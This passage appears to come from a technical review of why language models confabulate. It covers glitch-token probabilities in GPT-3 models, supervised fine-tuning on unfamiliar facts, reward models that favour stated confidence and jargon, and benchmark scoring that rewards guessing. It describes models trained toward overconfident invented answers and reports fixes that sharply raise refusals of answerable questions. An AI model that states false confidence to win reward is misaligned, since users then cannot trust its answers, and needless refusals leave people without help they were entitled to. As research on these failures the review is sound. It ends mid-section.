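| davinci-instruct-beta | "e" | 22.8% | babbage, 0.07% |

In the first three rows, the base model with the matching name ranks highest, which again suggests inheritance, although ada's lead over the other base models is slight. In the last two rows, no base model stands out. More importantly, none of these five instruct models was close to certain, and none of the favoured tokens was a leading candidate in a base model. Here fine-tuning turned an unlikely continuation into the model's favourite, rather than making a likely error nearly certain. Starting the search from the instruct models' favourites also exaggerates the average increase, because it misses tokens that fine-tuning made less likely.

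The near-certainty was measured with only one glitch token, one prompt and two assistants built from the same base model. Other glitch tokens reportedly gave similar results, but their probabilities weren't published. Because the prompt supplied the first words of the answer, the test also can't show whether fine-tuning made the models less likely to say they didn't recognise the string. It is therefore relevant to the confidence claim, but hardly at all to the frequency claim.

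There is evidence that the effect is not general even within text-davinci-003. Watkins prompted it 2,000 times, at a temperature of 0.7, for a poem about the glitch token " petertodd". The replies typically began with cheerful agreement, then introduced a poem about someone else. Other glitch tokens appeared instead, with " Leilan" in 1,042 of the poems, " Pyrrha" in 488 and " Skydragon" in 485. Only twelve poems mentioned " petertodd". The model confabulated fluently about what the user had asked, but it used several wrong names rather than settling on one.

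*GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) offers broader evidence that fine-tuned models don't generally answer glitch tokens with 99.99% certainty. It searched ten instruction-tuned models, from Llama 2 to Gemma 2, for tokens that left the model most uncertain about what came next when it was asked to repeat them. On average, 612 of the first 1,000 tokens tested were glitch tokens, about 10% more than the best earlier method found. A search for high uncertainty should have done badly if the models were generally that certain. But the search would miss glitch tokens that the models answered confidently, so it doesn't show how common confident errors are.

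### Was it reinforcement learning?

Many people attributed these models' certainty to RLHF. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper had described supervised fine-tuning, then training a reward model, then reinforcement learning. OpenAI also called the models on its API InstructGPT, so it was natural to assume they had been trained the same way.

*Mysteries of mode collapse*, a widely read post by the pseudonymous researcher janus, described text-davinci-002's habit of giving very specific answers with very high confidence. Its title originally included the words "due to RLHF". Janus then learned that OpenAI had not trained the model with RLHF, and published a correction, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*. OpenAI's own announcement had mentioned a "similar but slightly different" method in a side note that almost everyone had missed.

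OpenAI later published an index of its models that settled most of this. It listed text-davinci-002 under a method called FeedME, which is supervised fine-tuning on two kinds of text: demonstrations written by people, and answers from models that human labellers had given the top mark of 7 out of 7. The index put text-babbage-001, text-curie-001 and text-davinci-001 in the same group. The older davinci-instruct-beta appears to have had supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations only. Of the instruction-trained models whose token probabilities appear above, text-davinci-003 is the only one known to have had reinforcement learning against a reward model. (The index did not cover text-ada-001.)

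This undermines the simplest version of the stage claim. The model with the most extreme probability, 99.99% on "dis", had no reinforcement learning, and the model that did have it gave a slightly less extreme probability. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* reports the same pattern more widely. It finds a large loss of entropy more in text-davinci-002 than in RLHF models, and some RLHF models produce more varied output than their base models.

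Human preferences may still have contributed. FeedME trains by imitation, but human ratings decide which answers the model imitates. If labellers gave top marks to answers that sounded sure, the model would have learned to sound sure without any reward model. In a comment on the correction, a reader relays a reply from Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, that the rated answers came from "a mix of previously trained models". Some of these may have been RLHF models, in which case text-davinci-002 could have copied their certainty.

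Text-davinci-003 does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning either. OpenAI applied it after supervised fine-tuning, and the comparison has no checkpoint from between the two stages, so the log-odds increase of 7.13 is the total for both. Supervised fine-tuning may have produced all of it, or even a slightly larger increase that reinforcement learning then reduced. OpenAI also warned that it might have trained different models on different data, so a difference between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 may not be due to their training methods at all.

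The probabilities show that post-training can turn an even choice between two wrong words into near-certainty about one of them, and that this does not require reinforcement learning. Demonstrations alone may not be enough, since davinci-instruct-beta's most likely token had a probability of only 22.8%. This is weak evidence, however, because the comparison is across different base models and different prompts.

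### A base model that defines nothing

Experiments by Watkins on GPT-J, which had no instruction training, suggest that base models respond to meaningless inputs no less coherently than fine-tuned models do. If fine-tuning were what makes models invent, the base models' responses should be less coherent.

He was testing how far he could move the embedding of a word such as "broccoli" in some direction before GPT-J stopped defining it as a vegetable. The prompt was "A typical definition of", then the altered embedding, then "would be" and an opening quotation mark. He then inserted vectors sampled at random at various distances from the centroid (the average of all GPT-J's token embeddings). These are arguably more degenerate than any glitch token, since no string of text corresponds to them.

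GPT-J produced definitions even for points in embedding space that match no token. At the centroid of the token embeddings, and anywhere within a distance of 0.5 from it, the definition at temperature zero was always "a person who is not a member of a group". At a distance of about 1, where most real tokens lie, the definitions involved variations on group membership, as well as power, authority and states of being. Further out, they covered royalty, religious groups, animals and then many small objects, such as "a small round hole". The definitions were grammatical and often quite specific, but they had no basis because there was nothing to define.

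The result near the centroid is relevant to real glitch tokens because Rumbelow and Watkins found that GPT-J's anomalous tokens cluster there. In GPT-2 XL, such tokens tend to lie as far from the centroid as possible, so the result may not apply to other models. The result still suggests that a base model can have a stock answer for an embedding that carries no information, and that fluent confabulation does not require fine-tuning.

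Some readers objected that the definitions might be an artefact of the prompt, or of layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside the model and could make very different vectors look alike. The objection about the prompt has some merit, because almost any sensible continuation after "would be" and an opening quotation mark is a definition, and "I don't know what this means" would be strange inside the quotation marks.

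Definitions generated at temperature zero also don't show how confident GPT-J was, because the model outputs the most probable token at each step, whether that token has a probability of 0.9 or 0.05. These experiments count against the idea that only fine-tuned models confabulate, but they don't show whether fine-tuning would make GPT-J more certain of its definitions, as it seems to have done for "disperse" and "distribute".

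## How supervised fine-tuning sets the answer to unfamiliar questions

OpenAI's text-davinci-002, which was trained without reinforcement learning, assigned nearly all the probability to a wrong word. Models may therefore learn during supervised fine-tuning to answer even when they lack the relevant information. If so, preference fine-tuning can only strengthen or weaken that tendency. The case for this view starts with an argument about imitation. The experiments that test it mostly use real but rare facts, with one important exception.

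### The argument from imitation

SFT trains a model to reproduce what a demonstrator wrote, but it doesn't supply the information that the demonstrator relied on. Leo Gao described the consequence in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (2021), "behavior cloning" being another name for training on demonstrations. Suppose a person looks up a fact $h$ and then writes the text $x$. A model that lacks $h$ can at best match the overall distribution

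$$P(x) = \sum_h P(x\mid h)\,P(h).$$

Sampling a text from this distribution amounts to picking a value of $h$ at random, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each, and then writing as confidently as someone who had looked it up, so the text doesn't show that the value was a guess.

John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder and the lead developer of ChatGPT, applied this to chat assistants in a public lecture at Berkeley on 19 April 2023, released as the podcast episode *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*. In his example, as reported by The Decoder, the fine-tuning data pair a question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film with the answer "Solo". This teaches the base model to report what it has learned if it has learned this fact, and to name a film anyway if it hasn't. The people who write the examples can't tell which, because they don't know what the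 base model has learned. The same problem arises when a stronger model writes the examples, so Schulman predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers would hallucinate more.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Goldberg (2023) argued that a model trained on such an example might memorise that one answer, which would be harmless but useless, or might generalise and learn to make things up.

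Schulman's remedy was reinforcement learning. Demonstrations can teach a model the wording of "I don't know", but not when to use it. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers, so it should discourage invented ones, which are usually wrong. This is nearly the opposite of the suspicion that preference fine-tuning encourages confabulation. However, the remedy works only if the scorer can recognise a wrong answer. Schulman acknowledged that human raters often lack the information to do so, and said they go by "what's convincing, what sounds right". Goldberg pointed out that if a model never says "I don't know", reinforcement learning has no such reply to reward, so some supervised training on these replies has to come first.

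One reader of Goldberg's post objected that OpenAI's InstructGPT paper had found fewer hallucinations after SFT than in the base models or after RLHF. Another replied that the advantage over RLHF held only for the largest model. These results are weak evidence either way, because they come from tasks such as summarising, where the answer should stick to a supplied text. A model could learn to do that and still invent facts when it has no text to work from.

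### A blind guess for everything unfamiliar

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, turned the argument into a testable prediction. For a familiar training question, the base model already has associations that lead to the answer. For an unfamiliar one it has none, but it can still lower its loss by learning a single response distribution that suits the unfamiliar examples as a group:

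$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{unfamiliar}} L(P, s_i).$$

Here $L$ is the loss, and $s_i$ is the training signal for example $i$, which is the target answer in SFT and the reward function in reinforcement learning. The distribution $P_{\text{unf}}$ does not depend on the question. Kang and colleagues call it an intelligent "blind guess" and predict that the model will fall back on it on any unfamiliar question.

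Suppose two fine-tuning sets, A and B, contain the same 1,000 questions of the form "Which science does the term X belong to?" The base model has learned 600 of the terms but has no information about the other 400. Set A gives the true answer to every question. For the 400 unfamiliar terms, that answer is chemistry 200 times, biology 120 times and physics 80 times. Set B is identical except that the answer to all 400 is "I don't know".

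If answer $s$ occurs $n_s$ times among the 400, the model's loss on them is $-\sum_s n_s \ln P(s)$. Minimising this while keeping the probabilities summing to 1 gives

$$\frac{n_s}{P(s)} = \lambda \ \text{ for every } s, \qquad \text{so} \qquad P_{\text{unf}}(s) = \frac{n_s}{400}.$$

The blind guess is thus the mix of answers attached to the unfamiliar examples. The table shows the predicted replies when a user asks about "trelvane", a meaningless word. It also includes predictions for Set C, which has as many "I don't know" labels as Set B but scatters them at random over all 1,000 questions.

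| Reply | Set A | Set B | Set C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 50% | 0% | 30% |
| Biology | 30% | 0% | 18% |
| Physics | 20% | 0% | 12% |
| "I don't know" | 0% | 100% | 40% |

The model always names a science when trained on Set A and always declines when trained on Set B. With Set C, it declines 40% of the time, but it would decline just as often for "photosynthesis", because nothing in the training set links declining to unfamiliarity.

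The prediction for Set A is relevant to the frequency claim but not to the confidence claim. The model always answers, but its most likely answer has a probability of only 0.5, far below the 0.95 that counts as a confident error. Imitation would produce confident errors only if nearly all the unfamiliar examples had the same answer. In longer replies, the model may learn the form of the answer in this way but not its content. If every example begins "X is a branch of", the model can give that opening a probability near 1 without giving any particular branch a high probability. SFT could therefore explain why invented answers are fluent, but not why some of them are so confident.

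Kang and colleagues tested the prediction by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on three versions of the trivia dataset TriviaQA, with labels arranged as in Sets A, B and C. They measured how unfamiliar a question was by counting the wrong answers among 12 samples from the base model. As the test questions became less familiar, the Set A model gave more wrong answers, while the Set B model answered "I don't know" more often. The Set C model gave that answer at about the same rate throughout, although its training set contained as many "I don't know" labels as Set B's. To answer "I don't know" more often as questions become less familiar, a model therefore needs training examples that pair the phrase with questions it can't answer.

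A second test used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. In one training set, the answers to the unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. On unfamiliar test questions, the resulting model divided its probability between B and C, even when the right answer was A or D. When the answers to the unfamiliar training questions were spread evenly across all four options, the model's guesses were too. Ordinary ignorance does not easily explain why the first model favored B and C, because nothing in the base model would have made it avoid A and D.

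### Rewards and reward models

The same rule applied when Kang and colleagues used reinforcement learning. They gave a reward of +2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one, so a guess with a chance $p$ of being right earns on average

$$2p - 3(1-p) = 5p - 3.$$

In one version, abstaining also lost 3 points, so guessing was better whenever it had any chance of being right. In the other, abstaining lost nothing, so guessing was better only when $p$ was above 0.6. A random choice among four options has a $p$ of 0.25 and earns −1.75 points on average. On unfamiliar questions, the first reward led to more and more guesses and the second to more and more abstentions.

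This shows that reinforcement learning can move a model in either direction, but it does not test preference fine-tuning, because the reward depended only on correctness. Before reinforcement learning, Kang and colleagues had also used SFT to make the trivia model say "I don't know" 40% of the time, which avoided the difficulty that Goldberg described.

Their experiment with reward models is closer to what happens in RLHF. They trained models to judge whether an answer was right, using familiar examples in which half the answers were right and half were wrong. At test time, the reward model tended to score unfamiliar answers as right if all the unfamiliar training answers had been right, and as wrong if they had all been wrong, whether or not the answers were correct. A reward model can thus have its own default score for unfamiliar answers, and if that score is high, reinforcement learning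 will reward made-up answers.

Kang and colleagues then tested the effect on longer texts, using biographies and summaries of film and book plots. They trained one reward model on answers by GPT-3.5, which often contained true details that Llama 2 7B had not learned. They trained another, which they call conservative, on Llama 2 7B's own answers, in which most details about unfamiliar subjects were wrong. An automatic fact-checker supplied the rewards for both. Their 2024 preprint gives the average share of true facts in the texts the fine-tuned models wrote.

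| Training | Biographies | Plots |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 47% | 45% |
| SFT, then RL with standard reward model | 53% | 54% |
| SFT, then RL with conservative reward model | 64% | 80% |

Even training with the standard reward model, which greatly overestimated rewards on unfamiliar subjects, improved on SFT. The model trained with conservative rewards owed part of its advantage to vaguer answers. Asked about *Sam and Friends*, the SFT model invented a yellow dog and its owner, a boy named Jimmy. The conservative model wrote only that it was a series of short films featuring puppets, which is closer, although it was actually a television show. These reward models scored facts, so the results don't show how a reward model trained on human preferences would behave.

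### What happens when the model does learn the new facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues found in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) that memorising unfamiliar answers can do harm, contrary to Goldberg's assumption. They fine-tuned a base version of Google's PaLM 2 on questions generated from Wikidata, such as where a place is or who founded a company, and varied the share of facts the model had not learned. To classify a fact, they asked the base model the question with ten different sets of solved examples and took 17 answers for each. If none of the 170 answers was right, they counted the fact as unknown.

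The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Performance on new questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when the model could reproduce most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. Up to that point, the unknown examples did almost no damage, and removing them made little difference. The damage came later, as the model memorised them. Gekhman and colleagues summarised it with a linear model,

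$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|},$$

where $|D|$ is the number of training examples and each $N$ counts the examples of that kind that the model has learned to reproduce. If it memorises unknown facts amounting to a tenth of the data, accuracy falls by about 0.8 percentage points. The formula accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy. The same pattern held, with smaller effects, for types of question that were absent from the fine-tuning data.

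Lower accuracy is an indirect measure of confabulation, though, and the model also lost accuracy on facts that the base model had learned well. After 50 passes through a training set of only unknown facts, it answered 55.8% of the best-known questions correctly, compared with 95.6% when training stopped early. That looks more like forgetting than a learned habit of guessing. Kaplan and colleagues argued for this explanation in 2026, attributing such hallucinations to interference between new facts and old ones. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites another possible mechanism, in which newly learned answers become more probable even in irrelevant contexts.

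Replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know" changed the results substantially. The next table shows the outcomes per 100 test questions when half of the training facts were unknown. These figures are calculated from the accuracy and response rates reported by Gekhman and colleagues.

| Labels for unknown facts | Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | Stopped early | 43.0 | 57.0 | 0 |
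| True answers | 50 passes | 38.8 | 61.2 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | Stopped early | 36.3 | 22.4 | 41.3 |
| "I don't know" | 50 passes | 34.4 | 21.2 | 44.4 |

When training stopped early, relabelling removed about 35 wrong answers at a cost of about 7 right ones. The first row also separates the habit of answering from the damage done by memorising. At that point the model had learned few of the unknown facts, yet it already answered every question. Stopping early can therefore protect what the model has learned without teaching it to decline. (The developers of Llama 3 took a different precaution, according to Gekhman and colleagues, and tried to keep their instruction-tuning examples consistent with what the model had learned in pretraining.)

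### Matching the examples to the model's knowledge

If imitation is the problem, SFT should cause less invention when its example answers contain only what the base model has learned. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues tested this in *Stick to What You Know* (2026), using Qwen3-4B-Base and 3,468 prompts and answers from OpenAssistant, a collection written by volunteers. Their method, Recall Rewrite, splits each example answer into individual claims. A second language model writes five questions about each factual claim, and the base model answers each question twice. The claim stays if answers to at least two questions support it and answers to no more than two contradict it. Otherwise, the second model rewrites the example answer without the claim, or replaces the whole answer with a refusal if too little is left.

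Rewriting kept about 79% of the factual claims and turned 302 examples into refusals. One original answer correctly attributed some lyrics to the Beatles' "Dear Prudence", but the base model attributed them to U2's "Beautiful Day" in all ten of its answers, so the rewritten example says there is insufficient information. Such an example trains the model to decline a question to which it had a consistent but false answer, rather than one it had no basis for answering.

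Becker and colleagues then used UnknownBench, which has equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. It is the exception to the reliance on rare facts, because two of its three parts contain invented terms. One has questions about concepts named with made-up words, and another replaces nouns in real questions with things that don't exist. The third has questions with false premises. The last two columns show the shares of answerable questions that were declined, calculated from the precision and recall that Becker and colleagues report.

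| Questions | Unanswerable declined, standard SFT | Unanswerable declined, Recall Rewrite | Answerable declined, standard SFT | Answerable declined, Recall Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concepts | 43.9% | 66.3% | 11.7% | 26.6% |
| Invented nouns in real questions | 50.7% | 79.1% | 24.2% | 47.3% |
| False premises | 56.6% | 64.1% | 11.5% | 22.5% |

Recall Rewrite made the model decline many more questions about invented things, but it also roughly doubled the refusals of answerable questions. The gap between the two refusal rates is a better measure of whether the model can tell the two kinds of question apart. This gap grew from 32 to 40 points for invented concepts and from 27 to 32 for invented nouns, but shrank from 45 to 42 for false premises. Much of the effect is therefore a general increase in refusals, though the model also became modestly better at distinguishing questions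 with invented terms from answerable ones.

To isolate the cause better, Becker and colleagues kept the number of refusals in the training data at 302 and changed only the content of the other 1,777 answers. The base model's knowledge covered all the factual claims in one version of these answers, half in another, and none in the third. The model trained on the fully covered version declined to write 214 of 500 biographies, compared with 13 for the half-covered version and 4 for the version with no covered claims. Despite the 302 refusals in their training data, the last two models declined unanswerable questions about invented concepts and nouns only about as often as a model trained with standard SFT.

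This is the most direct support for the imitation argument, because it shows that unfamiliar details in the answers can cancel the effect of examples of declining to answer. However, it comes from one small model and one data set, and the answers also differed in length, averaging 16.5 claims in the all-known version and 12.6 in the version with no known claims.

The results also count against a strong version of the argument, in which the model gives its blind guess to everything unfamiliar. After standard SFT, the model refused only 4 of the 500 biographies of real people but declined 44% of the questions about invented concepts. If the strong version were right, these rates should be much closer. The two tests may count refusals differently, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the model treats an obscure person and a made-up word differently. Later training can also change how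 often a model refuses. Among the public checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, refusals on the same 500 biographies rose from 9 after SFT to 200 after DPO, although the training data changed along with the method.

### From rare facts to degenerate inputs

Kang and colleagues' unfamiliar questions were far from degenerate. They counted a trivia question as unfamiliar if the base model got it wrong in more than 6 of 12 samples, so the model could still be right five times. In the exam test, the threshold was a loss of 0.36 on the right answer, so a question could count as unfamiliar even if the base model gave that answer a probability of almost 70% ($e^{-0.36} \approx 0.70$). Gekhman and colleagues' unknown facts are closer to degenerate inputs, but they are still real facts about real things. The researchers considered training on made-up facts but decided against it because such facts might give different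 results.

Becker and colleagues' results extend to invented names, and in part to faulty questions. For an invented name, the effect should depend on whether the model processes it as unfamiliar. "Trelvane" offers few clues, but the familiar half of "entermolecule chemistry" may lead a model trained on Set B to answer anyway. None of these experiments included questions with missing information. They also don't show that SFT makes a model invent answers more often than its base model, since none measured how often the base model declined the same questions under a comparable prompt.

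There is no direct evidence that the blind-guess account applies to glitch tokens, and the one detailed case fits it poorly. If the account applied, the model's reply would resemble the answers to unfamiliar fine-tuning examples. But the "disperse" and "distribute" errors for " SolidGoldMagikarp" were already likely in the base model, so fine-tuning examples can't be their source.

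## What raters and reward models prefer

Supervised fine-tuning can teach a model to answer questions it has no basis for answering. Preference fine-tuning should strengthen that tendency if invented answers get more reward than admissions of ignorance, and weaken it if they get less. People who suspect that preference fine-tuning makes models confabulate more assume that invented answers get more reward, because raters like confident answers and developers train reward models on raters' choices. The main experiments on this assumption use ordinary questions and tasks, not degenerate inputs.

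### Hedged answers in preference data

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, searched four open preference datasets for phrases that mark certainty ("I'm sure") or uncertainty ("maybe"). Two came from OpenAI, one came from Anthropic, and the fourth is synthetic, so not all of the preferences came from people.

| Phrases in the text | Preferred texts | Rejected texts |
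|---|---|---|
| Marking uncertainty | 4.47% | 5.02% |
| Marking certainty | 2.72% | 2.95% |

Each comparison has one preferred and one rejected text, so these figures imply that a hedged text won about 47% of the time ($4.47/(4.47+5.02)$), and a text with a marker of certainty about 48%. Both differences are statistically significant but small. Raters seem to have mildly disliked hedging and had no preference for emphatic certainty. When Zhou and colleagues compared the texts pair by pair, raters chose plain text 9% more often than text marked as certain, and hedged text 9% less often than plain text.

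Even raters' mild dislike of hedging is uncertain, because the paired texts also differed in other ways. People and models may hedge more when they have less information, so raters may have been rejecting worse answers rather than the hedging itself.

However, the suspicion could be right even if raters don't like emphatic certainty. In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people trivia questions about capital cities, each with the opening words of an AI's reply, and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. They relied on replies marked as certain nearly 90% of the time, and on plain statements such as "The answer is" about as often. When the reply was hedged, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time. A plain statement that a train crash happened in North Tarrytown therefore sounds confident without any added emphasis.

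### Why raters miss errors in assertive answers

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo tested what a single quality score captures. They collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most written by four language models. One group of crowdworkers marked each text for ten types of error, and a different group rated its overall quality from 1 to 5. Hosking and colleagues then fitted a regression that predicts the quality score from the errors, where each weight is the expected drop in score when that error is present.

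Refusing to answer had the largest weight, while factual errors and misrepresenting the request had much smaller ones. A likely reason is that refusals are easier to spot. Crowdworkers' agreement with one another was 0.94 for refusals and 0.64 for factual errors, where 1 is perfect agreement.

This seems to directly support the idea that raters punish "I don't know", but only when the request is reasonable. The instructions for marking errors explicitly allowed a model to refuse an impossible request. A rater who marks down a refusal to explain how to make sloe gin might not mark down a refusal to give the date of an invented crash.

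In a second experiment, the researchers varied the tone of the responses with instructions that the raters could not see. One instruction was to respond "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way", and another was to be authoritative and persuasive. They also checked a sample of the responses themselves. The table gives the share of responses with a factual error, excluding refusals.

| Hidden instruction | Errors found by crowdworkers | Errors found by the researchers |
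|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers found errors in assertive responses at about a tenth of the researchers' rate (2.2% compared with 24.6%), but in cautious responses at more than half the researchers' rate. The difference for assertive responses is much too large to be chance. The researchers' sample was small, however (their percentages fit 14 errors in 57 assertive responses and 6 in 48 cautious ones), so it is unclear whether assertive responses really contained more errors. The researchers acknowledge that their ratings may have been biased.

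Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality, at 0.68. Hosking and colleagues point out that this doesn't show that raters reward assertiveness itself, because good answers may simply sound more assertive. The cautious instruction also told the model to behave as if it were unfamiliar with the topic, which raised refusals from 3.5% to 24% and made some answers useless. When asked about sloe gin, Cohere's Command model replied that it didn't know much about it and explained how to make ordinary gin instead. A rater could give that reply a low score because it is unhelpful rather than because it sounds unsure.

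The evidence that raters miss errors is therefore stronger than the evidence that they prefer confident answers. Either tendency may reward invented answers, since raters score a fabrication they don't notice as if it were a good answer.

Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, was more assertive than Command 52B at the same level of quality. They call this finding preliminary. The comparison does little to isolate the effect of preference training, because the base models differ and Cohere had also fine-tuned Command on preference scores.

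### Reward models and stated confidence

Reward models may exaggerate raters' preferences. Zhou and colleagues tested a public reward model that the OpenAssistant project had trained on the four datasets above. They gave it questions about capital cities with replies built on phrases such as "I think it's". On average, plain replies scored 4.03, replies marked as certain scored 0.82, and hedged replies scored −1.86. Under the usual formula for reward models, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged replies corresponds to a 99.7% chance that a judge prefers the plain one. Nothing in the datasets suggests a preference that strong. However, the questions covered only capital cities, and hedging about such an easily checked fact is arguably a real flaw.

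Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-3 models to mark how sure they were of their answers to exam questions. The base model davinci and the supervised model text-davinci-002 produced more markers of uncertainty than of certainty, while text-davinci-003, which was trained with reinforcement learning, produced more markers of certainty. The human data don't explain this difference, since raters in the open datasets did not favour markers of certainty over plain text, but the OpenAssistant reward model's scores might. A model told to include a marker can't give a plain answer, and the reward model scored certainty well above uncertainty. OpenAI's own reward model may have done the same, though there is no direct evidence, and the three GPT-3 models may also differ in their training data.

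Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran a more controlled test in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*. They took pairs of answers from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, and added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to each answer. They drew high confidence numbers at random from 7 to 10 and low ones from 0 to 3, and explained the scale in the prompt. In two conditions, the reward models scored two versions of the same answer that differed only in the number. They consistently gave the version with the higher number a better score, whether RewardBench lists the answer as good or bad. When the good answer had the low number and the bad answer had the high one, the models picked the bad answer much more often than they did without the numbers.

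Leng and colleagues tested ArmoRM, a standard reward model, and Tülu 2, a DPO model whose probabilities imply a reward. They note that reward model training datasets generally contain no stated confidence scores. If so, the models did not learn to prefer high confidence scores from comparisons between high and low ones. They must have generalized the preference from something else in the data, perhaps the general association of high ratings with good work.

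On a multiple-choice test of common sense, supervised versions of Llama 3 8B and Tülu 2 stated a range of confidence scores, while the versions trained further with RLHF or DPO stated mostly high ones. This comparison isolates the effect of preference training, but the test only included questions with real answers.

### Two corrections: PPO-M and PPO-C

Leng and colleagues then tried to remove the bias from RLHF. They started with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard RLHF algorithm.

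PPO-M changes the reward model. Each training example contains a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, and each answer appears once with a high confidence score $c_{\text{hi}}$ and once with a low one $c_{\text{lo}}$. Further training of the reward model lowers

$$-\ln\sigma\big(r(y_w,c_{\text{hi}})-r(y_w,c_{\text{lo}})\big)-\ln\sigma\big(r(y_l,c_{\text{lo}})-r(y_l,c_{\text{hi}})\big).$$

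The first term teaches the reward model to favour high confidence on preferred answers, and the second to favour low confidence on rejected ones.

PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores during reinforcement learning. It removes the confidence statement from the answer, obtains the score $r$ for the rest, and compares this with a running average $\bar r$ of recent scores. The adjusted reward is

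$$r' = r + 2\,(r-\bar r)\,(s-0.5),$$

where $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose an answer scores one point below average. If the model stated a confidence of 0.9, it loses another 0.8 points, but if it stated 0.2, it gains 0.6.

The table shows the calibration error (ECE) of Llama 3 8B's stated confidence when it answered without writing out its reasoning. "PPO with confidence" is a control in which a quarter of the single-turn training prompts asked for a confidence score, but the reward model was uncorrected.

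| Test | SFT | PPO | PPO with confidence | PPO-M | PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.895 | 0.839 | 0.803 |
| Science questions | 0.093 | 0.068 | 0.096 | 0.027 | 0.032 |
| Common sense | 0.208 | 0.173 | 0.222 | 0.121 | 0.046 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.461 | 0.425 | 0.548 | 0.399 | 0.349 |
| Counting objects | 0.505 | 0.508 | 0.497 | 0.479 | 0.441 |
| Professional knowledge | 0.431 | 0.408 | 0.495 | 0.385 | 0.332 |

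In this table, ordinary PPO improves calibration over SFT on four of the six tests, although Leng and colleagues write that it makes calibration worse. Calibration improved mainly because the model got more answers right. On TruthfulQA, for example, accuracy rose by 5.4 percentage points while the calibration error fell by only 3.6, which suggests that stated confidence rose by roughly 2 points. With another model, Mistral 7B, PPO raised the error slightly, for example from 0.163 to 0.177 on the common-sense test.

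The control condition is better evidence of harm. When the uncorrected reward model scored answers that included a confidence statement, calibration error was above the SFT level on five of the six tests. On the counting task, the model was right 50.3% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.497. Accuracy and calibration error add up to 1, so the model stated full confidence in practically every answer.

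PPO-M and PPO-C both reduced the error on every test, but they seem mostly to have made the model less confident in all its answers. On the common-sense test, PPO-C cut the error from PPO's 0.173 to 0.046, but the probability that a right answer had a higher stated confidence than a wrong one stayed at 58%, where 50% is chance. To help with invented names, a correction would have to lower confidence on those names in particular, and these results give little sign that either method is that selective.

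PPO-C also gives the model no reason to state a moderate confidence. Its adjustment is linear in $s$, so the best choice is 1 if the answer is likely to score above average and 0 if it is likely to score below. (*Beyond Binary Rewards*, another 2025 proposal, avoids this by adding a Brier score to a reward for correct answers.)

A bigger limitation for degenerate inputs is that neither method checks whether an answer is true. PPO-M treats preferred answers as correct, and PPO-C does the same with answers that score above average. If a reward model scores a fluent account of an invented train crash above average, PPO-C rewards the language model for stating high confidence in it.

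### Vague and jargon-heavy answers

Reward models also respond to stylistic features that could make an invented answer look better. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested five: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. For each feature, a language model rewrote an answer to add more of it, then rewrote that version to remove it. Comparing the two rewrites, rather than a rewrite and an original, keeps side effects of rewriting from distorting the result. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with the scores of four reward models.

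On average across the features, the reward models' preferences conflicted with the human majority's in 39.4% of cases. For vagueness and jargon, they conflicted more than half the time. One example of jargon turned a sentence about exercise and healthy blood pressure into one about "hemodynamic homeostasis".

The training data offer a partial explanation. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons used to train these reward models, people chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one of the two answers contained it. As with hedging, a small imbalance in the data accompanied a much stronger preference in the reward model. The reward models may have learned to treat jargon as a sign of quality. Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced the average disagreement from 39.4% to 32.5% by adding training pairs in which the rejected answer had the unwanted feature.

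The preference for jargon fits the suspicion that preference fine-tuning makes models confabulate more fluently. A reward model might score a pseudo-technical definition of "entermolecule chemistry" above a plain statement that the term is unknown. The preference for vagueness is harder to interpret. Rewarding vagueness could make a model less likely to invent specifics such as dates and places. But a vague answer about an invented term still treats the term as real, so fewer false details would not mean more admissions of ignorance.

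### The grading argument

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that guessing survives post-training largely because of how developers evaluate their models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average and abstaining earns none, so guessing never lowers a model's expected score.

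They propose subtracting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, where $t$ is a confidence threshold stated in the question. The expected score for answering is then

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only if $p$ is greater than $t$. For $t=0.75$, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The paper gives 2 for this case, but the formula gives 3.) The next table shows the expected score for answering, while "I don't know" earns zero throughout.

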